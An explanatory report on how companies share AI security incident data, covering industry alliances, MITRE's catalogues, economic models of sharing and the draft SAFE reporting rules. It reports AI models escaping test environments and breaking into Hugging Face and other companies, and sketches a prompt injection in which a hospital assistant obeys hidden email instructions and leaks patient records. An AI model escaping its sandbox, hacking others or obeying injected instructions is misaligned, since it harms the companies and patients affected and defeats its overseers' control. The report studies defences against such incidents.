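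These tools don't tell other members who has been attacked or how. SAFE, the alliance's plan for exchanging such information, was still a proposal in August, and five members led the drafting. The alliance's 120 members therefore aren't directly comparable with the 16 or 17 in Secure AI, because the first figure counts those who signed up and the second counts those who did the work. The alliance's membership also leans towards companies that sell technology. Capital One is one of very few banks in it, whereas Secure AI had five.

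Joining the alliance also expresses a political position. The alliance supports open-weight models, which anyone can download, change and run, and at its launch it asked policymakers to treat them as "defensive assets, not liabilities". At the time, US officials were debating whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that NVIDIA benefits from every model that creates demand for its chips. A company could join because it agrees with NVIDIA about regulation, without intending to share anything about attacks. John Strand, who owns a security firm, told Muncaster that many new AI security initiatives are trying to set industry standards before governments legislate.

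### Why OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stayed out

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the founders, and SiliconANGLE reported on August 4 that they still hadn't joined. Muncaster could not find out why. Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at the software firm Exabeam, told him that the major frontier developers "need to be at the table".

Only Anthropic's absence has a reported reason. The technology news site The Stack wrote in *Anthropic insists it's not pushing open weight AI ban, but* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stayed out of the alliance because he worried about abuse of open-weight models. But Amodei's post, which Anthropic published on July 27, doesn't mention the alliance. It responds to an open letter that many technology companies had signed a few days earlier in support of open-weight models. The reported reason is plausible, but the post alone doesn't establish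 it.

Amodei agreed with the letter that open weights widen access and give customers more control. He disagreed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to deploy. He denied wanting a ban on open-weight models and called for mandatory safety tests on all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

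A recent case supported NVIDIA's position. In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, closed models blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran an open-weight Chinese model on its own computers to examine more than 17,000 actions. The case shows that defenders sometimes need a model that no outside company can switch off or restrict. It doesn't settle whether open weights help defenders more overall, which Amodei disputed.

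A disagreement over open weights is a weaker explanation for the absence of OpenAI and Google, because both signed the letter, according to Axios. OpenAI may have found joining awkward because the alliance launched six days after it disclosed its models' role in the break-in. Hugging Face was a founding member, and NVIDIA's launch announcement used the break-in as its main argument for open models.

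All three work with others on security. In March 2026 they joined Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and others in giving $12.5 million to improve the security of open-source software (Linux Foundation, 2026). They also helped found the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project that started in July 2024 under OASIS Open, a standards body.

CoSAI separates paying from contributing more clearly than the alliance does. Companies pay to become premier or general sponsors, but anyone may contribute technical work. The founding premier sponsors were Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and PayPal. The Journal of Cyber Policy's *OASIS Coalition for Secure AI Welcomes EY, Protect AI, Trend Micro* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cisco, Chainguard, Cohere, GenLab, OpenAI and Wiz as founding general sponsors, and reports that EY, Protect AI, Trend Micro and Zscaler later became premier sponsors.

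| Developer | Secure AI, either phase | Open Secure AI Alliance | CoSAI founding sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No | No | Yes, general |
| Anthropic | No | No | Yes, general |
| Google | No | No | Yes, premier |
| Meta | No | No | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes, premier |
| Amazon | No | Yes | Yes, general |
| SpaceXAI | No | Yes | No |

Eight of CoSAI's 14 founding sponsors are also in the alliance, so adding up the members of different bodies would count many companies twice. One of the eight is Wiz, a security firm that Google agreed to buy in 2025, which gives Google an indirect link to the alliance.

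A company's sponsorship of CoSAI doesn't show how much information it shares. CoSAI began with three workstreams on good practice. SiliconANGLE (2024) describes the first as a way to help software teams check their machine-learning systems for security risks, with a taxonomy of common vulnerabilities and a scorecard. A company can help write a taxonomy without revealing any attacks on its own systems, so the frontier developers' presence in CoSAI doesn't make up for their absence from Secure AI.

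### Who governs the newer coalitions

According to AI News' *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) by OASIS*, a governing board manages CoSAI's technical agenda, and a steering committee of experts from companies and universities oversees its workstreams. Sponsors can therefore tell which body made a decision.

The Open Secure AI Alliance started with less structure. NVIDIA led it for five weeks, then handed it to the Linux Foundation on September 2, 2026. The foundation said its "neutral governance" would speed up work on shared security tools, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026). The alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* invites companies, researchers and governments to join through an online form, but lists no board or fees.

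The handover removed one possible objection to joining, that a competitor or supplier was in charge, but The Stack reported at the time that OpenAI and Anthropic still hadn't joined. The foundation has also taken a side on open weights. It signed the open letter and argued on launch day that policymakers should treat open models as defensive assets. A developer that objects to the alliance's politics therefore has as much reason to stay out as before.

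### Depending on one steward

MITRE has run ATLAS from the start, although the Center's members choose which projects to support and so influence which parts of ATLAS grow. MITRE also runs ATT&CK and two older catalogues of software flaws, so trouble at MITRE could affect several resources at once.

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, or CVE, gives each publicly disclosed software flaw its own number. MITRE runs it for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security. The numbers let a software maker, a security firm and a customer know that they are talking about the same flaw. The weakness behind the ShadowRay attacks is CVE-2023-48022, so a company that reads the ATLAS case study can search its own systems for that number.

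On April 15, 2025, MITRE warned CVE's board in a letter that its government contract to run the list would expire the next day. The government extended the contract by 11 months at the last moment. Several board members announced a new non-profit, the CVE Foundation, because they thought a list used worldwide should not depend on a single government sponsor.

The threat was mainly to new records, since copies of the existing ones would have stayed online. If MITRE had stopped work, companies would have kept finding flaws but might have given the same flaw different names, or names that others didn't recognise. Thousands of companies had built CVE numbers into their software, but they had no say over the contract and had about a day to prepare.

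ATLAS is less exposed in one respect. According to *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense* (Sundar, 2025), the Center is privately funded, and 16 of its members supported Secure AI in 2024. If one leaves, the others can carry on, as they did when six dropped off the list. But it isn't clear who pays for the everyday upkeep of ATLAS outside that project. MITRE mainly runs research centres for the US government, and ATLAS could lose staff or office support if that work were cut heavily, even if every private member kept paying.

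Despite this risk, there is a good case for a neutral non-profit. Rivals can work together under a host that competes with none of them, as CrowdStrike and Fortinet did in Secure AI. A single steward can also keep names and numbers consistent, and a non-profit has less reason than a company to charge for the results. NVIDIA gave up the alliance after five weeks, which suggests that even a powerful company saw advantages in a neutral host.

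The alliance's history also weakens this argument a little. More than 120 organisations, many of them rivals, joined while NVIDIA was still in charge. Companies evidently don't need a neutral host to sign up or publish code. They may need one to share confidential evidence, but the alliance had not yet tested that.

The first objection concerns who has influence. The 14 members of the Center's Advisory Council include representatives of four banks, several security and technology firms, a hospital company and one non-profit, but nobody from a university or a small business. A steward can be neutral between its members and still neglect those who can't afford to join. If banks pay for much of the research, attacks on banks will probably get more attention than attacks on schools.

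An organisation can be neutral between companies without being neutral between countries. A French hospital that relies on ATLAS or CVE depends on an American organisation, and CVE also depends on an American agency's budget. Other governments could reduce that dependence by paying for part of the work. Australia has made a start with ATT&CK, where a government sponsor paid MITRE to connect techniques to the country's security manual.

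A second catalogue would protect users if MITRE failed, but companies would have to submit their evidence twice and security staff would have to translate between two sets of names. Broader funding for ATLAS, the existing catalogue, looks like a better first step. Anyone can already download all of ATLAS, so another organisation could take it over if MITRE stopped maintaining it. That organisation would still need editors who can judge whether an attack is real, and a funder to pay them, before its copy went out of date.

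## Why competitors share or withhold what they know

Rivals can take their evidence to a neutral organization like MITRE, but each company still has to decide whether to share it. According to DefenseScoop's *NATO taps MITRE to lead AI adoption and assurance ‘exploratory teams’*, MITRE's Christina Liaghati said in 2023 that executives at Microsoft and Google had told her they could not simply call a friend at the other company about a serious flaw they had found in their own system, even if it probably affected both companies.

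Since the early 2000s, economists have studied why companies are reluctant to share information about ordinary cybersecurity. Their models explain why companies may stay silent even when all of them would gain from sharing, and why fierce competition sometimes makes them more willing to share.

### A two-company example

Suppose that companies A and B each discover an attack that would also work on the other. The figures here are imaginary. Reporting the attack costs a company $10,000 in staff time and an average of $20,000 in damage to its reputation, since customers sometimes hear about the flaw. The report saves the other company $50,000.

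| | B reports | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A reports | Each gains $20,000 | A loses $30,000, B gains $50,000 |
| A stays silent | A gains $50,000, B loses $30,000 | Neither gains anything |

Reporting costs A $30,000 and helps only B, so A is better off staying silent whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both stay silent, although each would have gained $20,000 if both had reported. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. But if a report saved the other company only $25,000, it would cost more than it saved, and both would be right to stay silent.

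Reciprocity can lead the companies to report attacks if they expect to find more. Suppose each reports only as long as the other has done so. By staying silent, A gains $50,000 once and nothing afterwards. By reporting, it gains $20,000 in every exchange. If each exchange has a 60% chance of being followed by another, A can expect an average of 2.5 exchanges, so reporting also earns it $50,000. Above 60%, reporting pays better. But this works only if A can tell when B is withholding something, which is difficult because a company that reports nothing may have nothing to report.

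Anonymity alone isn't enough to make A report in a single exchange. If a host removes names, the expected damage to A's reputation falls to $2,000, but a report still costs A $12,000 and helps only B. Anonymity does make reciprocity easier, because A now needs only a 24% chance of another exchange for reporting to be worthwhile. But the host must keep track of who reported, because members can't respond to a rival's silence if they can't identify the rival.

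A host can also make reporting a condition of membership, so that only companies that report can see others' reports. If A expects B to report, A now gains $20,000 by reporting and nothing by staying silent, so it reports. If A expects B to stay silent, A would still lose $30,000 by reporting, so it stays silent too. A new exchange therefore needs some founding members that others trust to contribute. It also needs someone to check the reports, or members will qualify by submitting useless ones that take little effort to write.

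Security firms often don't face this dilemma because, unlike the victim of an attack, they benefit from publicity. When a firm such as HiddenLayer reports a flaw in another company's product, it advertises its own skill. If that publicity is worth $40,000, the firm profits from reporting even if nobody else ever does. This probably helps explain why ATLAS has attracted so many demonstrations by researchers.

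### Why sharing tempts firms to spend less

A company may have reason to withhold information even if reporting is free and does no harm to its reputation. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms that each choose how much to spend on security. Firm 1 spends x₁ and would lose L₁ in a breach. Firm 2 spends x₂ and shares a fraction θ₂ of what it learns, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The probability of a breach at firm 1, P, depends on its own spending and on θ₂x₂, the part of firm 2's spending from which it benefits. Firm 1 chooses x₁ to minimise its expected loss plus its spending:

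P(x₁, θ₂x₂) × L₁ + x₁

Each extra dollar a firm spends on security reduces the risk by less than the one before. The firm stops spending more when another dollar would reduce its expected loss by only a dollar.

In the simplest version of the model, a dollar's worth of shared information protects a firm as well as a dollar of its own spending. In one of the paper's numerical examples, two firms would spend 10 and 8 units of money without sharing. When the first shares a quarter of its information and the second shares half, they spend about 6.9 and 6.3, nearly 5 units less in total, and are as safe as before.

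However, they have cut their spending too far, because each firm ignores the protection its spending gives the other. Their combined costs would be lowest if they spent about 14.9 units in total, but they spend only about 13.1. This is *free-riding*, or relying on others to pay for a shared benefit.

Sharing can make a firm less secure. In another of the paper's examples, a firm that receives shared information cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off because it saves more than the added risk increases its expected losses. But the model does not count harm to anyone outside the two firms, such as customers, who might be worse off.

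So far, the firms in the model have not been able to choose how much to share. When Gordon and colleagues let them choose, both shared nothing. The more firm 1 shares, the less firm 2 spends on its own research, and the less firm 2 can then share in return. Firm 1 therefore has a reason to withhold, but only if firm 2 is sharing something. If firm 2 shares nothing, firm 1 loses nothing by sharing in this model, which leaves out staff time and leaks.

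The model also assumes that a firm's losses don't depend on whether its rival suffers a breach, which probably makes it too optimistic for close competitors. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a firm has a further reason to keep quiet if it gains customers when its rival is hacked.

One proposed remedy is to charge each member of a sharing group for the losses that other members actually suffer, minus a fixed subsidy. The subsidy equals the losses those other members would be expected to suffer if everyone shared fully and spent the right amount on security. A firm that withholds a warning then pays for the losses this causes, and if everyone does share fully and spend the right amount, the charge and the subsidy cancel out on average. But the group's organiser would have to verify every loss and know how spending affects each member's risk, which no organiser could do for AI systems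 today.

### When competition encourages sharing

One might expect fierce rivals to share least. Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, found conditions in which they share more. Their model adds customers. Two firms sell similar products, and each first decides how much to invest in security, t, and how much information to share, s, again from 0 to 1. They then set their prices, p. Firm 1's sales are:

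q₁ = a₁ − b₁p₁ + b₂p₂ + B₁

Here a₁ is firm 1's basic demand, b₁ is how strongly customers react to its price, and b₂ is how readily they switch between the two products. B₁ is the effect of security on firm 1's sales. It rises when firm 1 invests more in security and falls when its rival does. It also rises when the rival shares information, because customers have more confidence in a firm that learns from others. It falls as firm 1 shares more, because what it shares may leak.

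Leaks were a concern in 2003. That January, the software firm NGSS cut ties with CERT, a US centre where companies reported security flaws, claiming that CERT had passed NGSS's findings to third parties.

Firm 1's reward for sharing is that it can charge more. The information it shares makes firm 2's product more attractive, so firm 2 can raise its price, and firm 1 can then raise its own without losing as many customers. When customers switch more easily, a price war would do more damage, so each firm gains more by avoiding one. Greater competition therefore leads to more sharing in this model. In the imaginary example above, A would report even in a single exchange if this reward exceeded $30,000.

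Larger firms also share more because they spread the benefit over more sales. When one firm shares, it encourages the other to share and invest more, whereas Gordon and colleagues found free-riding. If one firm commits first, both earn more.

Customers pay higher prices when competitors share, but Gal-Or and Ghose found that society as a whole still does better with sharing than without. They also found that firms acting independently share less than would be best, and warned that members of a sharing group might use it to fix prices, which would reduce the benefit.

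The result depends heavily on customers. If a rival's shared information doesn't bring a firm more business, neither firm shares. A firm may also do better to stay out of sharing if customers already think its rival is more secure. If security costs grow with sales, shared information can help a rival cut its costs and undercut the firm that supplied it. Neither paper tests its model against data, so choosing between them depends partly on whether customers notice that companies are sharing. A bank's security staff might ask a supplier about this, but most chatbot users probably never will.

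### How a US sharing programme lost most of its members

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has run Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free, voluntary programme, since 2016. Participants' computers exchange defensive measures and *indicators*, which are technical signs of an attack such as the address of a malicious server. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS OIG) audits the programme, and its report *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives these figures.

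| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The volume of indicators shared is a poor measure of how willing companies are to share. It collapsed in 2022 after one federal partner, which had supplied about 9 million indicators, stopped taking part. It recovered in 2024 mainly because of one private security platform, which supplied 89% of the collection open to all participants and 83% of the collection for federal agencies. The number of participants is a better measure, and it fell by 65% from 2020 to 2024.

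FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reported in 2024 that auditors blamed poor outreach for the fall in participation, and the 2025 audit repeated that finding. But better recruitment might not have kept members who got little value from the service. DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) covered 2019 and 2020, when participation was near its peak. Participants told the auditors that most indicators came without enough context to act on. A security team that receives an address with no explanation of who used it or how can't tell whether blocking it will stop an attack or cut off a customer.

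Fear of lawsuits is a weaker explanation. The 2015 law behind AIS gave companies liability protection throughout the decline, and a stopgap keeps it in place until December 11, 2026, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

The 10 participants who gave feedback for the 2025 report found AIS useful, but the auditors had approached 135, and satisfied members may have been more likely to reply. The programme costs about $1 million a month, or about $114,000 a year for each participant in 2024. That overstates the cost per user, because some participants are ISACs or security companies that pass the data on to many others. The Record reported that the 2024 audit also criticised gaps in the information about the programme's funding, so it is hard to tell whether its value for money has changed.

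### What 4,000 volunteers added

Many private sharing groups require members to contribute before they receive anything. This keeps out free-riders, but also organisations with little to offer. The COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition instead let anyone join and gave its results away. Joshua Saxe, a specialist at the security firm Sophos, founded it in March 2020 to track criminals and hostile states exploiting the pandemic. Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues joined openly as researchers and measured what it achieved (*Helping hands*, 2022).

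Pooling seemed likely to help, because earlier studies had found that different companies' lists of threats overlap very little, so each company misses much of what the others see. More than 4,000 people and organisations signed up within three months. Of these, 738 joined the group for submitting indicators, but only 47 submitted any, and ten users made 90% of the contributions.

That imbalance needn't be a failure. Bouwman and colleagues point out that a few people also write most open-source code. The bigger problem was how the coalition checked submissions. It automatically added a web domain to its public blocklist only if at least ten scanners on VirusTotal, a service that combines many security products, already rated it malicious. This kept false alarms rare but shut out new threats, which volunteers had joined to find. Only about 5% of the domains that users submitted got through,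 and most of the list came from security companies.

Bouwman and colleagues compared the list with existing defences, such as browser warnings and action by domain registrars, to see whether it gave defenders new information. Those defences had acted first on 58.4% of the listed domains but on only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19, so the coalition was usually ahead on its chosen subject. However, COVID-19 domains made up just 2.6% of the nearly 47,000 listed, or roughly 900 that existing defences had not yet caught.

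The goodwill also faded quickly. Activity peaked within two weeks, and by July members were writing fewer than ten public posts a day. People may work unpaid for a while during an emergency, but they need a reason to stay in a permanent exchange.

### What is different about AI

Only a handful of companies build frontier AI, so theoretical models of two rival firms fit them better than they fit the hundreds of organisations in AIS. Reciprocity should be easier in a small group, because the same companies deal with each other repeatedly and will notice if one never contributes. Anonymity is harder, because if a report describes an attack on a popular coding agent, the other members can probably guess whose agent it is, even if the report doesn't name the company.

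Reports about AI threats can also reveal more than other security reports. The address of a malicious server reveals almost nothing about the company that reports it. But to explain how an attacker got past a model's safeguards, a developer may have to describe the safeguards, how it trained the model or what a customer typed. Rivals could use some of this to improve their own products, and attackers could use it against the model. Removing the company's name would not help much, because the report would still contain these details.

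The benefits of sharing are probably larger too. Developers train many models on similar data with similar methods, so an attack on one may work on several, as the executives told Liaghati. A flaw that rivals also have is less embarrassing to admit. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, a leak harms a company less if its rival has shared information as well, since customers then have no obviously safer product to choose. Because both the costs and the benefits are higher, the models can't predict whether AI companies will share more than other companies do. They suggest that developers will be most willing to share information about weaknesses that affect everyone, when the descriptions reveal little about any one company's model.

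Copying AIS's automated approach would probably not work well. Software can block a server's address, but an attacker can reword a malicious prompt endlessly. A defender therefore needs to know why the prompt worked, which is the kind of context AIS participants said was missing.

The evidence on AI-specific sharing consists mostly of membership counts and expert opinion, so it can't be compared directly with the figures for AIS or the coalition. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), experts from industry, government and civil society ranked information and incident sharing second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness among possible improvements to AI security. Some of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security services, but those companies would gain more directly from other items on the list, such as audits. The ranking shows that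 experts want more sharing, but it doesn't show whether sharing has prevented attacks. The organisers of an exchange such as SAFE could provide better evidence by publishing how many members report anything and how often those reports contain information the other members didn't already have.

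## How confidential incident reports are collected and passed on

A company that reports an AI incident in confidence shares details it would not publish, so it will want to know who can read them and what those readers may do with them. MITRE and the Frontier Model Forum each run a scheme with its own rules on both points, and the Open Secure AI Alliance has proposed another, called SAFE. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* examined nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries. It also compares such systems by whether they accept near misses, whether anyone enforces reporting, and what happens after a report arrives.

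### MITRE's open form

MITRE launched its AI Incident Sharing initiative on October 2, 2024, as part of the Secure AI project. Anyone can submit a report through a public website. MITRE accepts reports of accidents as well as attacks, so someone could report a breach that an agent causes on its own, even though such a breach has no obvious place in ATLAS. MITRE passes anonymised reports to a group of organisations it calls trusted contributors.

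Suppose a hospital's AI assistant obeys instructions hidden in an email and sends out a patient's records. The hospital reports the incident on the form. MITRE removes the hospital's name and shares the report with the group, which includes a bank that uses the same assistant. The bank can then stop its own assistant from emailing files to strangers. In return, MITRE considers the hospital for membership, which would let it receive other organisations' reports.

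This gives organisations a weak incentive to report. MITRE promises only to consider them for membership, and its announcement doesn't require members to keep reporting, so a company might qualify with one report and then read others' reports without submitting more. The announcement also sets no deadlines and no date for making a report public. MITRE said that the scheme built on two years of incident sharing among ATLAS users, but didn't say how many incidents they had shared, so a company deciding whether to take part can't tell how many reports it would receive each year.

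### What the frontier developers agreed

In March 2025, all six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed an agreement to share information with one another. The Forum had the same members in June 2026, when its director gave evidence to a US congressional subcommittee (Meserole, 2026).

Members can share information before anything has gone wrong, such as a *jailbreak* (an input that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) that no one has yet used to do harm. The Forum had helped notify researchers at other firms about jailbreaks Anthropic was publishing and OpenAI's reports on misuse even before the agreement, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement turned these occasional contacts into a permanent channel with legal protections.

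The Forum relies more on limiting what members may do with a report than on hiding its source. The Forum's May 2026 issue brief lists nine permitted uses, all concerning safety or security. For example, a member may use a rival's jailbreak to test its own model or to generate training data that closes a known safety gap, but not to make its chatbot more popular. Permitted and forbidden uses will sometimes be hard to separate, because a model that resists manipulation is also a better product, and an engineer who has read how a rival's safeguard works can't forget it.

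Outsiders can't check how well the agreement works. A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* pointed out that the agreement's full text isn't public, so it's unclear how, or whether, the Forum enforces it. In February 2026, the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The May brief adds that this sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements". Neither document describes any of the improvements or gives the number of reports.

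The most specific account of the agreement in use comes second-hand from an online article, *Frontier Model Forum*, which cites a Bloomberg report that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share ways of detecting Chinese attempts to copy their models. If that is right, it fits the economists' prediction that rivals share most readily when a threat affects them all. But this kind of sharing also protects the companies' profits most directly, so it's poor evidence that they would be as open about their own mistakes.

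### The breaches that prompted SAFE

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face disclosed an attack on its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*).

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that developers quickly found similar, previously undiscovered or undisclosed incidents at other firms. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Anthropic's models had also escaped their test environments and hacked other companies. On August 4, two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, the Linux Foundation published the SAFE draft for comment. Hugging Face helped to write the draft, which SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data* linked to these cases.

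The order of events is a good argument for an exchange. The other developers probably had the evidence in their own records, but they didn't know to look for it until OpenAI went public. A confidential warning could have prompted them to look sooner. OpenAI and Anthropic already had a channel for such a warning, since both belong to the Frontier Model Forum and its agreement covers models' ability to act autonomously. It isn't known whether either company used that channel before going public.

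### What SAFE would require of members

According to Axios, SAFE members would have to report when an AI system gets into someone else's system without authorisation, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that it has no permission. The draft states that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". A company would still have to report its agent's attack on a real business if it had thought the agent was attacking a simulation. This rule matters because the July breaches happened during tests.

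Members would also report certain near misses, presumably including an agent that tries to enter a customer's database and fails only because the password has changed. The Forum argues in its brief that near misses belong in voluntary channels, because broad reporting duties produce too many reports and discourage companies from sharing early warnings. SAFE would fall between the two, since joining is voluntary but members would then commit to reporting.

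SAFE could quickly receive more reports than its analysts can handle. If one in 10,000 of Uber's 200,000 daily agent sessions contained a reportable near miss, Uber alone would send SAFE 20 reports a day. The final rules will need a reporting threshold high enough to keep the number manageable, but low enough that members still report near misses and not only incidents that have already done harm.

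After an incident, members would have to preserve the prompts, a trace of what the agent did, and its *tool calls* (the commands it sent to other programs). They would also keep records of the identities, permissions and credentials the agent used. With these records, an investigator could tell whether the agent stole a password or a careless employee gave it one. The two cases may look identical to the victim, but they need different fixes.

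TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines*, from a company newsletter, objects that such a list also determines which incidents can reach the exchange. An operator that never recorded its agents' tool calls would have little to submit, and might look safer than a careful rival with complete records. SAFE could reduce this problem by requiring members to keep basic records at all times, rather than only to preserve existing records after an incident.

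The records would need protection because they could contain customers' private messages and working passwords. Someone who broke into the exchange might use those passwords to break into members' systems too. Members could reduce the risk by changing any exposed passwords before they report, and by sharing the full records only if investigators ask for them.

### The Hugging Face breach on SAFE's timetable

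The draft sets a series of deadlines. Axios and Cybersecurity Dive report most of them, and TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* lists all of them. The last column shows the dates OpenAI would have had to meet if the deadlines were counted from July 21, when it disclosed its role. OpenAI must have known about its role before then, so its real deadlines would have been earlier.

| Deadline | What the member does | OpenAI's date |
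|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notifies the affected organisation | July 21 |
| 72 hours | Notifies customers if there is a credible exposure of data | July 24 |
| Four business days | Sends SAFE a first confidential report | July 27 |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, when appropriate | August 20 |
| 90 days | Provides an update on repairs | October 19 |

Hugging Face would already have known about the break-in when OpenAI notified it, but it would have learned who was behind it. OpenAI would have had to explain in the confidential report what it had asked the agents to do and how they got out of the test. SAFE's analysts could then have compared this account with Anthropic's cases and looked for a common cause, such as a test environment with an unnoticed internet connection. They might have recommended a control and published a test for it, which any other developer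 could have run that week.

SAFE would have led to a closer examination of the incident, but it wouldn't have informed the public any sooner, since OpenAI disclosed the incident a month before the deadline for a public report. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* found that voluntary investigations of recent incidents, including this one, produced concrete lessons but left important questions open because their scope was limited. An outside group with access to OpenAI's records might have answered some of them. The staged deadlines would also have given the investigators time, since SAFE would require only a first report after four business days. The Forum warns in its brief that early deadlines produce unreliable reports if they assume that a company already knows the root cause.

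All this assumes that OpenAI was a member of the alliance, which it had not joined. If SAFE had existed in July with the same member companies, only Hugging Face would have had a duty to report. Hugging Face could have supplied its record of the agents' actions, but OpenAI had the prompts and the details of the test. An exchange can't establish why an agent misbehaved if the agent's developer isn't a member. The Frontier Model Forum had the opposite gap, because it included OpenAI but not Hugging Face. Of the two schemes already running, only MITRE's would have taken reports from both companies.

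### What is binding and where the draft stands

SAFE's rules are not yet binding, and if the alliance adopts them, they will apply only to companies that choose to join. According to the Linux Foundation, SAFE would focus on learning rather than on blame or enforcement, so a member that missed a deadline might face no penalty beyond embarrassment. The duty to publish after 30 days is weaker still. Cybersecurity Dive quotes it as being "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", which a cautious company could cite to delay publication for years.

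Members would also report at their own legal risk. TinyFish quotes the draft's statement that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", and points out that a victim's lawyers could demand the records that SAFE tells a company to preserve. An alliance of companies could not have removed that risk in a draft, because only legislators can.

The Open Secure AI Alliance invited anyone to comment on the draft of SAFE in its public online repository. Within a week, Julien Soriano, a deputy head of security at NVIDIA, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". But NVIDIA had helped to write the proposal, and most potential critics had hardly had time to read it. In early September the alliance's website still listed SAFE as its current request for comments. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, expected the move to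 make companies more willing to share their operational experience.

| | MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Frontier Model Forum | SAFE (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people report | Attacks and accidents involving AI systems in use | Weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities | Breaches by AI systems and certain near misses |
| Who can report | Anyone | Six member companies | Members |
| Who reads the reports | Trusted contributors that MITRE has approved | The other members | SAFE's analysts; affected organisations get a separate notice |
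| Main protection | MITRE removes identities | Members may use the information only for safety and security | Confidentiality of the first report |
| What comes back | Anonymised incident data | Other members' findings | Recommended controls, and possibly tests and detection rules |
| When the public learns of it | No set date | When members choose to publish | After 30 days, with exceptions |
| Number of reports | No figure in MITRE's announcement | No figure in the Forum's updates | None while it remains a proposal |

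### Two aviation schemes, often confused

MITRE and the alliance both point to aviation as evidence that confidential reporting works, but they refer to different programmes. The alliance cites the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for individual pilots, controllers and other aviation workers. MITRE compares its AI scheme with Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which pools data from airlines.

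In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* (August 2026), Gabriel Accascina, a former private pilot, describes using ASRS. He once flew into a corner of restricted airspace because another radio call drowned out part of the controller's instruction to remain clear, and he thought he had been cleared to enter. Nobody was hurt, but the same mistake could have been fatal on a busier day. He reported it because NASA has no power to punish pilots and would protect his identity, and because prompt reporting gave him limited immunity.

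Each part of ASRS removes a reason not to report. Reports go to NASA instead of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying. NASA removes the names and sends the pilot proof of filing. If a pilot reports an inadvertent violation within ten days, the FAA waives the penalty. According to TinyFish, people have filed more than a million reports, and NASA has never exposed a reporter's identity.

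ASIAS uses data that aircraft record on ordinary flights, as well as reports from crews. The FAA and the airlines started it in 2007. MITRE, which is neither an airline nor a regulator, holds the data. Airlines take part on condition that nobody uses the data to discipline them or their crews. MITRE's analysts combine the data and show each airline how it compares with the industry, without revealing any competitor's figures.

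Suppose an airline finds that its pilots often descend too steeply towards a certain runway. It can't tell from its own data whether its training is poor or the runway is difficult, but data from other airlines can help it find out before there is an accident. If pilots from every airline do the same, the approach procedure is probably at fault and the FAA can change it. If only one airline has the problem, it should look at its training.

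SAFE's supporters mix these programmes with a third part of aviation safety, the investigation of accidents. Justin Boitano of NVIDIA told Axios that the software surrounding an AI agent is like a flight recorder because it can see everything the agent does. But ASRS collects written accounts from people, while flight recorders mostly serve accident investigators and programmes such as ASIAS. The difference affects how much confidentiality a company can expect. A pilot who writes to NASA knows that the report will stay confidential, but a SAFE member would report in confidence on the fourth business day and then, in serious cases, might have to publish an account of the incident within the month.

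### How well the analogy holds

Accascina thinks the comparison with ASRS is sound, but he trusted ASRS because it is run by NASA, a public body with no commercial interest in flying, and SAFE has no equivalent. SAFE would be built around the organisations taking part, with governments present only as "non-controlling observers". The draft proposes independent governance, but if staff from a security company help to analyse the reports, they will learn which rivals' customers need help. MITRE is closer to NASA because it sells no competing product and already handles airlines' secrets.

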